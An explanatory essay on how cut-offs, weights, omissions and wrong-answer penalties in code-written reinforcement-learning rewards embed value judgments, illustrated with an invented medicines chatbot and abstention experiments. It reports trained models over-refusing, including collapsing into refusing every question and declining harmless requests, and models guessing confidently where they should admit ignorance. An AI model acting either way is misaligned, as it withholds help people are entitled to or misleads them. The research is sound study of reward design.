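# Hidden Value Judgments in Code-Written Reward Functions

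## What a code-written reward is, and when a choice in it is a value judgment

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce high-scoring attempts more often. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method late in training, once a model can already follow instructions. Much of the reward function is often ordinary code, with cut-offs, weights and exclusions that engineers choose. Some of these choices settle questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a clear answer with a gap in it is better than a complete one that few readers can follow. An engineer can settle such a question without noticing, because in the code it looks like any other setting.

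### How a reward trains a system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, begins with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The engineer supplies only a score, which is 1 point whenever the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat flips the heater on and off at random at first, but over many rounds it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, because that earns more points.

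With a language model, the attempt is a whole written answer. The model writes several answers to the same question, the reward function scores each one, and the update, as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes it, makes the choices behind high-scoring answers more likely and the choices behind low-scoring answers less likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares the answers with each other. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the formula:

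advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the advantages, so only the relative distances between the answers' rewards matter.

A code-written reward computes an answer's score directly from rules and numbers that people wrote down. In the older approach, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, lists predefined rules as a separate source of reward and cites the accuracy and format rules behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical example, a few lines of Python that return 1.0 if the answer sits between the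 required markers and 0.0 if it does not. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes replacing the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Mixtures are also common. The system in *Robust Rubric Rewards* scores answers against a list of criteria, but a length rule sets the final reward to 0 whenever an answer exceeds the limit.

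Code-written rewards reflect the choices of whoever wrote the rule, despite their reputation for objectivity. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), another survey, credits them with eliminating the "subjectivity" of human feedback. They do remove the raters' subjectivity, since a program gives the same answer the same score every time and can't be swayed by flattery. But Verma, who works almost entirely with programs as judges, warns that a program can still check the wrong thing, and reports a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

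Developers use outcome rewards to encourage the result they want, such as a correct answer, and shaping rewards to encourage behaviour that they think will help the system learn. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026), on models that find errors in translations, describes a shaping reward that gives −1 to any output shorter than 1,000 characters, to help the model recover its reasoning ability early in training. But the training algorithm receives both kinds of reward as a single number and optimizes all of it, so a shaping reward can affect the finished system as easily as an outcome reward can.

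### An invented reward for a chatbot

Suppose a health service trains a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. For each question a pharmacist has listed the key facts that a good answer should contain. An engineer writes this:

```python
def reward(question, answer, key_facts):
    if len(question.split()) < 5:
        return None                        # filter: skip this question
    found = facts_found(answer, key_facts)
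    share = found / len(key_facts)
    accurate = 1 if share >= 0.8 else 0    # threshold
    plain = readability(answer)            # 0 = hard to read, 1 = easy
    return 0.7 * accurate + 0.3 * plain    # two weights
```

By setting the threshold at 0.8, the engineer has decided that an answer may miss one key fact in five and still count as fully accurate. The engineer has also weighted accuracy at 0.7 and plain wording at 0.3, and the second weight determines how much the chatbot will do for people who read with difficulty. The chatbot gets no practice on questions like "Ibuprofen while pregnant?" because of the filter, which looks like routine data cleaning.

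Now take three answers to a question with ten key facts, and move the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Answer | Key facts found | Readability | Reward (advantage) at 0.8 | Reward (advantage) at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough and dense | 9 | 0.2 | 0.76 (+0.32) | 0.76 (+1.41) |
| B, plain, two facts missing | 8 | 0.9 | 0.97 (+1.03) | 0.27 (−0.71) |
| C, plain, three facts missing | 7 | 0.9 | 0.27 (−1.35) | 0.27 (−0.71) |

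At 0.8, training pushes hardest towards answer B, but at 0.9 it pushes away from B and towards A. Changing one digit changes what kind of adviser the chatbot will become, and the code doesn't show which digit is right. The right value depends on whether patients suffer more from a missing fact or from a page they cannot follow.

### A test for value judgments

*Is there an ethics of algorithms?* (Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson, 2011) gives a test for value judgments. An algorithm contains one if and only if designers who accept different value judgments would, all else being equal, have a rational reason to design it differently.

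Putting a list of words in alphabetical order does not meet the test for a value judgment, because each list has one correct output and designers with different values have no reason to disagree about it.

Medical images are noisy, so software that labels each cell in an image as diseased or healthy will make mistakes wherever its cut-off is set. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the diseased cells but mislabels more of the healthy ones. A doctor worried about missing an illness will want a low cut-off. A scientist gathering statistics on a population will probably want a high one, because later research builds on earlier findings and a false one can mislead it. Both are rational, and they have the same evidence about the same cells. Kraemer and colleagues find the same problem in heart scans, where a cut-off between light and dark pixels determines the estimated volume of blood and, in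 borderline cases, the diagnosis. The correct cut-off can't be derived from first principles, and they write that engineers typically choose a value that "seems reasonable".

The test applies to a program's design, not its output. Software that ranks options by criteria the user has typed in will produce sentences like "option X is best", which is a value judgment, yet designers with very different values could write the same software. A reward function returns only a number, but its design may contain many value judgments. Even the thermostat's 2-degree band is one, because someone worried about fuel use has a reason to widen it and someone caring for a newborn has a reason to narrow it.

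### How much evidence is enough

Thresholds are especially likely to involve value judgments, for a reason philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. It goes back to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. To accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. We should demand far more confidence in a buckle for a seat belt than in one for a trouser belt. Similarly, a program that recognises human shapes with 75% accuracy is good enough for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy. The accuracy figure is a fact, but whether it is high enough depends on what happens to people when the program is wrong.

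The chatbot's reward has the same structure. Finding key facts in an answer is imperfect evidence that the answer is good, so the code will sometimes reward bad answers and sometimes fail to reward good ones. The 0.8 sets the balance between those two errors, and training applies that balance to every answer it scores.

In a well-known objection to the argument, Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists should never accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and leave the decisions, with the values these involve, to others. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about how probable something is. Defenders of value-free science answer that reporting a degree of confidence does not count as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson leaves that dispute open and observes that most machine-learning programs go beyond probabilities to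 classify and decide.

Jeffrey's way of avoiding value judgments works even less well for a reward function. The nearest equivalent would be to remove the threshold and make the reward equal to the share of facts included, so that eight facts out of ten score 0.8 and nine score 0.9. But every fact then counts equally, so leaving out a warning about internal bleeding lowers the reward by as much as leaving out the colour of the tablet. Designers who consider one omission worse than the other would write different code.

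Picking whichever number gives the best result on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, doesn't settle the matter either, because someone still has to decide what conclusions the result supports. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk to this step, using a contest in which models did poorly at predicting how people's lives would turn out. Interpreting that result takes a value judgment about how to weigh two risks: wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict could make public policy less effective, and wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could misdirect public money.

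*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, adding whipped cream to the pie should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A function that returns a single number cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a thorough answer and a readable one are on a par, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 impose a ranking that the reasons do not supply, and somebody has to commit to it. The standard economic model of rational choice does not allow for parity, and someone who accepts that model may insist that a correct pair of weights exists. The weights would still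 be a value judgment, because finding the correct pair would mean working out how much readability matters compared with accuracy.

### Tacit judgments and omissions

A value judgment is tacit when someone makes it without stating it, or having it reviewed, as a value judgment. This can happen even when they act in good faith and publish the number. *Tulu 3* gives −10 points to any answer that breaks off before its end. The figure appears in a table of training settings, directly above the learning rate, and the report explains that it encourages the model to complete its responses. Readers have to work out for themselves that this puts an unfinished answer as far below a wrong answer as a wrong answer is below a right one. That may be sensible, but it is a judgment about how bad different failures are.

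Reuse also makes value judgments tacit. Engineers build software from existing components, relying on a specification of what each one does rather than examining how it works. Kraemer and colleagues point out that the specification typically leaves out whether the component leans towards false alarms or towards misses. The component's first author may have thought hard about that choice, but the next user adopts it without considering it. Reward weights are reused in the same way. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a reward of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, a split taken from an earlier paper.

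The hardest value judgments to spot are those that don't appear in any line of code. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with one recommended dose for everyone. The clinical trials had not allowed for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Treating the male body as the standard case kept things simple, and it had the same effect as deciding that women's safety counted for less, without anyone having to write that down.

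Leaving a term out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero, which is as much a setting as 0.3. The chatbot's reward has no term for advising a patient to see a doctor, so training will neither encourage nor protect that advice, except where a pharmacist listed it as a key fact. Every reward function omits infinitely many things, and most of them do not matter. The test of Kraemer and colleagues applies to omissions too, so leaving a term out is a value judgment if designers with different values would have had a reason to include it.

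### Is every line of code a value judgment?

If a filter, a weight and even an absence can be value judgments, one could object that perhaps everything is, and that the label is no longer useful. Some accounts are open to this objection. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), technical choices are value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics that the builders think desirable. By that wording, choosing a faster way to sort a list would also be value-laden.

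Kraemer and colleagues' test is narrower. Two versions of a reward function that give every answer the same score will train the same system, so designers who disagree about how the chatbot should treat people have no reason to prefer one version. By this test, variable names, the order of independent lines and the sorting method are not value judgments. Under group relative scoring, neither is the overall scale of the rewards. A designer who hates wasting electricity would have a reason to prefer faster code, but that reason concerns the resources used in training and has no bearing on what the chatbot learns to do. Johnson also restricts the claim to algorithms that work on real-world data and whose decisions affect people.

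The complaint is partly right. The test gives a yes or a no and does not measure importance, so many trivial choices will pass it. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 passes, but it has no effect on a question with ten key facts, where an answer needs eight of them under either threshold. The results differ only on much longer lists. For example, an answer with 19 facts out of 24 earns the accuracy credit at 0.79 but not at 0.80.

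Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 denies the accuracy credit to every answer with exactly eight of the ten facts, even though the change looks just as small. How much that matters depends on how many answers have exactly eight and which two facts they tend to leave out. Johnson treats programs as value-laden to the extent that they depend on things people care about, so the question is one of degree.

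By this test, the chatbot's reward contains several value judgments. One is the ratio of the two weights, since doubling both would leave every advantage unchanged. The others are the 0.8, the five-word minimum, the decision to count all key facts equally, the choice of readability formula, and the omission of any terms that a designer with other priorities would have added.

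## How the penalty for a wrong answer sets a confidence threshold

The reward for the medicines chatbot has no term for admitting ignorance. The answer "I don't know, please ask a pharmacist" contains no key facts, so it earns credit only for readability. With a readability of 0.9, it scores 0.27, the same as an equally readable answer in which every fact is false. The engineer never decided that misleading a patient is no worse than referring them to a pharmacist, but the code scores the two equally.

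Researchers who want a model to admit ignorance often give it 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. The engineer's choice of λ determines how sure the model should be before it attempts an answer.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Call the model's chance of being right on a particular question q. An attempt earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, so on average it earns

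q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

An abstention always earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when (1 + λ)q − λ is above 0, which means

q > λ / (1 + λ)

C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. When q is exactly λ/(1 + λ), answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. Researchers also calculate indifference points like this one for the rewards of self-driving cars.

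| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Average reward for an attempt that is 70% likely to be right | Average reward at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.50 |

An engineer who wants a confidence threshold of t can set the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). High thresholds need very large penalties. A 90% threshold requires a λ of 9, and a 99% threshold requires a λ of 99.

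The formula describes a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right and always picks the option with the higher average reward. Trained models often behave quite differently, as the experiments below show.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Many code-written rewards fall in the top row of the table. In *Tulu 3*, for example, an abstention would earn nothing, like a wrong answer. Under that rule, an attempt with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

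Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models still invent facts after training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A student has the same reason to guess on an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. If two models have the same information, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher. Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the benchmarks developers use to compare models, and they want the scoring changed. But the same grading is arguably worse in a reward, because training on the reward changes the model directly. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The wrong answers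 and abstentions all score 0, which is below the group's average, so they get the same negative advantage, and training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a falsehood.

Setting λ to 0 is a value judgment by the test of Kraemer and colleagues, because it could be reasonable for a brainstorming tool but not for a medicines chatbot. Developers can easily make this judgment without noticing, because the code contains no number for anyone to question.

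A rule can also encourage caution without a visible penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a scheme that Kalai's group proposed in a later version of their paper: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns t. If t is 0.9, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be correct, the same threshold as with a λ of 9. A reviewer who checked only the penalty for wrong answers could miss this threshold, because the penalty is 0.

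*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL, a method for training models to abstain, uses a λ of 1. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50%, even though they look like a neutral starting point. With these rewards, a model that is 51% sure should answer, whether the question is about a film or a drug interaction.

### A quiz, a medical question and a legal one

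In a quiz, the organiser has already chosen λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. If wrong answers lose nothing, λ is 0 and contestants should guess. If each wrong answer loses a point, λ is 1.

Medicine has no such rulebook. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the medical threshold just above 99%. That may be prudent for a patient who can call a doctor in the morning, but the scheme sets the penalty for abstaining at 0, and a patient with no doctor to call may end up guessing the dose alone. Suppose going without an answer is as bad for that patient as losing 2 points on the same scale. With a λ of 9, answering at confidence q is then better than abstaining when 10q − 9 is greater than −2, so the threshold drops from 90% to 70%. The single λ also gives every wrong answer the same penalty, whether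 it is a tenfold overdose or a misremembered brand name.

The right λ for an AI legal assistant depends on the user's situation as well as the topic. A solicitor who checks every citation before filing loses only a few minutes to a wrong lead, and would want a low λ. A tenant asking how many days remain to contest an eviction could lose their home because of a wrong answer, though possibly also because of no answer. Both might type the same question, and a reward function with one λ would apply the same penalty for a wrong answer to either of them.

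An engineer working alone on a training script seems unlikely to know everything needed to set the penalty. The developer knows how often the model is wrong, a doctor or lawyer knows what usually follows from a mistake, and the person asking knows what they stand to lose and whom else they could ask. Mohamadi and colleagues call the choice of λ empirical and recommend basing it on error rates, abstention rates and the reward in deployment. Those measurements show how each λ affects a model, but they can't determine how many unanswered questions are worth accepting to avoid one mistake.

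### What models do under different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues tested their method, Reinforced Hesitation, by training the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with six different values of the penalty λ. The task was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. With λ at 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ at 10, it got less than 1% wrong, and with λ at 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

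The trade-off was similar but gentler when they trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. Accuracy on the problems the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. The last figure is above the 91% threshold that a λ of 10 implies, as it should be, because the threshold is the minimum certainty at which answering is worthwhile, and most answered problems are more certain than that.

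No model scored best under every penalty. On the puzzles, the model trained with a λ of 0 averaged 0.837 when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained with a λ of 10 averaged 0.559 with a penalty of 20, whereas a model that always abstains gets 0. The refusals at a λ of 20 therefore look like a failure of training, since a model of the same size scored better by answering many of the puzzles than it would have by abstaining.

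Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, help explain what went wrong. They took a model that answered 70.1% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly and calculated that answering everything would earn nothing on average if the penalty were 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Then they trained the model with penalties above and below that value.

| Penalty | Confidence threshold | Abstention after 100 steps |
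|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the critical value (0.59) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times (1.9) | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times (2.9) | 75% | 6% abstained or gave no usable answer |
| Four times (9.4) | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At four times the critical penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. According to the formula, it should have kept answering those and refused only the uncertain ones. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. The penalty seems to have changed how often the model answered overall more than which problems it answered.

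In the run at 1.25 times the critical value, the model kept answering because it got better at maths. Its accuracy when it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, so answering again earned more reward on average than not answering before the model had stopped doing it. At four times the critical value, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well below the required 90%, and the model stopped answering in both.

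Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, traced the same kind of collapse to losses on hard questions, which taught the model to refuse in general. They mixed easy factual questions, which the model usually got right, with hard ones, which it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although the model still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. The usual safeguard, a term that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, had weakened to almost nothing by the time it was needed. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

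Both studies used small models, and Che and colleagues built their mixture of questions to produce the effect. A larger model they tested also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Still, how cautious a model becomes depends on both the penalty λ and the difficulty of the training questions, so a colleague who adds a batch of hard questions can turn a selective model into one that refuses everything, without changing the reward function.

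### Why the written penalty may not be the one that acts

Changing λ can also fail to have the effect the engineer intended. Group relative policy optimization divides by each group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same number has no effect. He and colleagues show that in many groups, changing λ alone has no effect either.

The table shows the calculation for three penalties, using a group of eight answers, six right and two wrong, with no abstentions. The value for a right answer comes first and the value for a wrong one second.

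| λ | Rewards | Group mean | Distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25, −0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0.50 | +0.50, −1.50 | 0.87 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 9 | 1, −9 | −1.50 | +2.50, −7.50 | 4.33 | +0.58, −1.73 |

Raising the penalty moves the two rewards further apart, but the standard deviation grows in the same proportion, so dividing by it cancels the increase. If a share ρ of the group gets the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), neither of which depends on λ. The same cancellation happens in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

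The penalty can make a difference only when a group contains all three outcomes. With four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, an abstention has an advantage of −0.30 when λ is 1 and +0.42 when λ is 9. Training therefore discourages abstaining at the lower penalty and encourages it at the higher one, as the engineer intended. But He and colleagues found that groups with three different rewards were rare from the start of a training run and became rarer.

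Che and colleagues work out what happens once a model has become so reluctant that a typical group contains at most one attempt. In a group of eight, a single right answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. A single wrong answer gets −2.65, whatever λ is. The average push towards answering is then

2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65(2q − 1)

which is positive whenever q is above 50%. So in this situation every penalty behaves like a λ of 1. An engineer who wrote 4.5, intending a threshold of 82%, would be training the model to answer questions on which it is only 55% or 70% likely to be right. TruthRL's λ is already 1, so its results could not have exposed this particular problem.

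Subtracting the mean without the division avoids this problem. Bottman and Oblomkov did this throughout, and Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with a version of the algorithm that does the same, so the penalties in those experiments kept their size. The division can override the penalty chosen for a wrong answer, although engineers have every reason to treat it as a technical setting, and its defenders say it makes training faster and more stable. Someone who reviewed only the reward function would see "−9" and have no reason to suspect that the penalty's size could change in training.

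### Letting the user choose

If the right λ depends on who is asking, one solution is to let the user write a confidence target p into the prompt. With a target of 0.9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. During training, the reward function sets the penalty to λ = p/(1 − p).

An early attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, drew targets at random and trained a single model on all of them. The model's error rate hardly changed with the target. Mohamadi and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When a single model was given λ in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. They argue that training treats a changing penalty partly as noise, and so settles close to the average.

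He and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing by the standard deviation, and their method, RLEC, skips that step. Without it, questions with high targets can outweigh all the others, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. They therefore multiply all three rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target rises. With the factor fully applied, a target of 0.9 gives 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, so the threshold stays at 90%. They phase in the factor during training.

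When the target in its instructions rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model behaved almost identically under every target, which is good evidence for their diagnosis. But the model also behaved almost identically under every target when they left the division out and applied the shrinking factor in full from the first step. Two rewards that set the same threshold in theory can therefore train different models, and the cancellation is only one way a penalty can lose its effect.

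An accuracy of 81% also falls short of the 90% the user asked for, and the gap can be far wider. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions of which the model could answer only about 5%, its accuracy fell below the target by 38 points on average. A model that got every attempted question wrong would have missed by 45. A user who types "0.9" and asks about an obscure fact would have no way of telling that the system can't deliver that accuracy.

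Models without special training follow instructions about when to abstain even less reliably. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. Even at the highest penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. Moon reports a somewhat better result from the later work by Kalai's group, in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

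In tests on 12 versions of small open models, Moon distinguished how willing a model was to abstain from whether it followed the stated threshold. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. So a model can abstain often without adjusting to the threshold. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct. Training one of them to follow thresholds gave inconsistent results. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, and 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

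Che and colleagues would let ordinary software, rather than the model, decide when to withhold an answer. During training, the model answers every question and estimates its confidence. The software then withholds answers below a confidence threshold, which the operator can change without retraining the model. Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour for scientists. The design worked well in their tests, where a 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy, though in a single run. It depends heavily on whether the confidence estimates remain accurate on new material. When Moon adjusted a model's estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set with a 75% threshold, the model scored worse than it would have by refusing every question.

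User-set targets are most attractive for people like the solicitor, who understand the stakes and can check how the system performs on their kind of question. But these targets shift less of the judgment to the user than they seem to. RLEC was trained only on targets up to 90%, so the 99% threshold that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis is outside its training range. Most people, like the tenant with the eviction notice, will probably type no number, so the developer still has to choose a default for them.

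## How weights price safety against helpfulness

After deciding how sure a model should be before it answers, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give the other qualities of an answer. Developers usually combine these qualities in a weighted sum, like the one in the medicines chatbot's reward. The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another. If safety has weight a and helpfulness has weight b, a gain of a/b points of helpfulness offsets a loss of one point of safety.

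With the chatbot's weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for readability, an inaccurate answer can never outscore an accurate one. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, an inaccurate answer with a readability of 0.9 would score 0.54, while an accurate one with a readability of 0.2 would score 0.52. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it "compensation" when an answer misses a critical criterion but makes up the lost reward on easier ones.

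How the reward trades one score against another depends on the spread of the scores as well as their weights. If readability has a weight of 0.3 and nearly all of the chatbot's answers have a readability between 0.5 and 0.6, readability can change the reward by only 0.03 among those answers, whatever the engineer intended.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI tried to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Human raters had made this difficult because they fell back on their own views where their instructions left gaps. When ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a preference like that often means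 paying people to label the data again.

The method starts from a written policy that the model should answer harmless requests, firmly refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions, and give a gentler, more sympathetic refusal to people who say they want to harm themselves. The researchers broke these three responses down into 21 yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it contains disallowed content. A grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. On 518 answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time.

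Rules then combine the propositions into five classes, listed here from best to worst.

| Class | Example, when someone asks how to make a bomb |
|---|---|
| Ideal | A short apology and a plain refusal |
| Minimum acceptable style | A refusal that also cites the safety policy |
| Unacceptable | A refusal that condemns the user |
| Illogical | A remark about pizza |
| Disallowed | The instructions |

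The total reward for an answer is a sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model that OpenAI trained only on people's judgments of helpfulness, with no dangerous requests in the data. Each φ is the probability of one proposition or one class, and each w is its weight. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on which response the policy calls for.

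Nobody typed in the weights. The researchers had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, used the policy to rank the four, and let an algorithm search for weights that reproduced the ranking. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the algorithm tries to reduce this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

The loss reaches 0 once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the bomb-making instructions 3 points and the polite refusal 1. The refusal must lead by 1 point overall, so the fitting pushes the rule-based terms towards favouring it by 3 points. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. With the largest grader, the fitted reward scored a flawed answer above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for firm refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests.

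The researchers then trained three versions of a model comparable in size to GPT-4 and judged the answers themselves, without knowing which version had written each one. The version trained with human safety data gave no unsafe answers but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. It refused, for example, to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. With rule-based rewards, 97.3% of the answers were safe, and the model answered 97.0% of harmless requests. With training for helpfulness alone, 93.6% of the answers were safe, and the model answered 98.1% of harmless requests.

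### The value judgment in the F1 score

Mu and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards, 95.8 for the helpfulness-only version and 91.7 for human safety data. F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages, 2xy/(x + y). It counts both equally but lies closer to the lower one, so it favours models that do well on both. Someone who thinks an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal has a rational reason to use a different formula, so the choice of F1 is a value judgment by Kraemer and colleagues' test.

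In a weighted average, the ranking depends on the weight given to safety. If that weight is w, human safety data scores 100w + 84.7(1 − w) and rule-based rewards score 97.3w + 97.0(1 − w). Human data is 2.7 points better on safety and 12.3 points worse on avoiding needless refusals, so the two are level when 2.7w = 12.3(1 − w), which gives a w of about 0.82. At that weight, one percentage point of unsafe answers counts as much as four and a half points of needless refusals, which is hardly an extreme view if the unsafe answers include instructions for weapons. Human safety data ranks first when w is above 0.82, and the version trained only for helpfulness ranks first when w is below about 0.24.

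The researchers also compared the models with automated graders, and there the order reverses sooner.

| Evaluation | Human safety data: safe answers, harmless requests answered | Rule-based rewards: safe answers, harmless requests answered | Human data ranks first if safety counts for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 100%, 84.7% | 97.3%, 97.0% | 82% |
| Automated, OpenAI's own prompts | 99.0%, 84.4% | 94.0%, 95.0% | 67% |
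| Automated, two public sets of prompts | 99.8%, 95.5% | 96.0%, 99.5% | 51% |

On the public prompts, a reader who cares even slightly more about safety than about answering would rank training on human safety data first. The automated evaluations on those prompts reused propositions from the rule-based reward, which if anything should have favoured the model trained on it. Rule-based rewards still look like the better method for a general chatbot, mainly because refusing 15% of harmless requests makes a product irritating to use. But that is a view about what a chatbot is for, which can't be established from an F1 score of 97.1.

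### Weights set by hand

In an appendix, Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with round numbers. An ideal answer scored 1, one of minimum acceptable style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1. They chose these values because they are evenly spaced. As a result, a refusal that condemns the user scores 2/3 of a point less than a slightly clumsy refusal, and explaining how to build a bomb scores only another 2/3 less.

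One set of runs used the original rule weights, and another multiplied them by ten. The scale of the helpfulness score didn't change, so the rules in the second set counted ten times as much relative to it. Both sets used smaller models than the human evaluation did.

| Reward | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 89.9 |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 |
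| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 |

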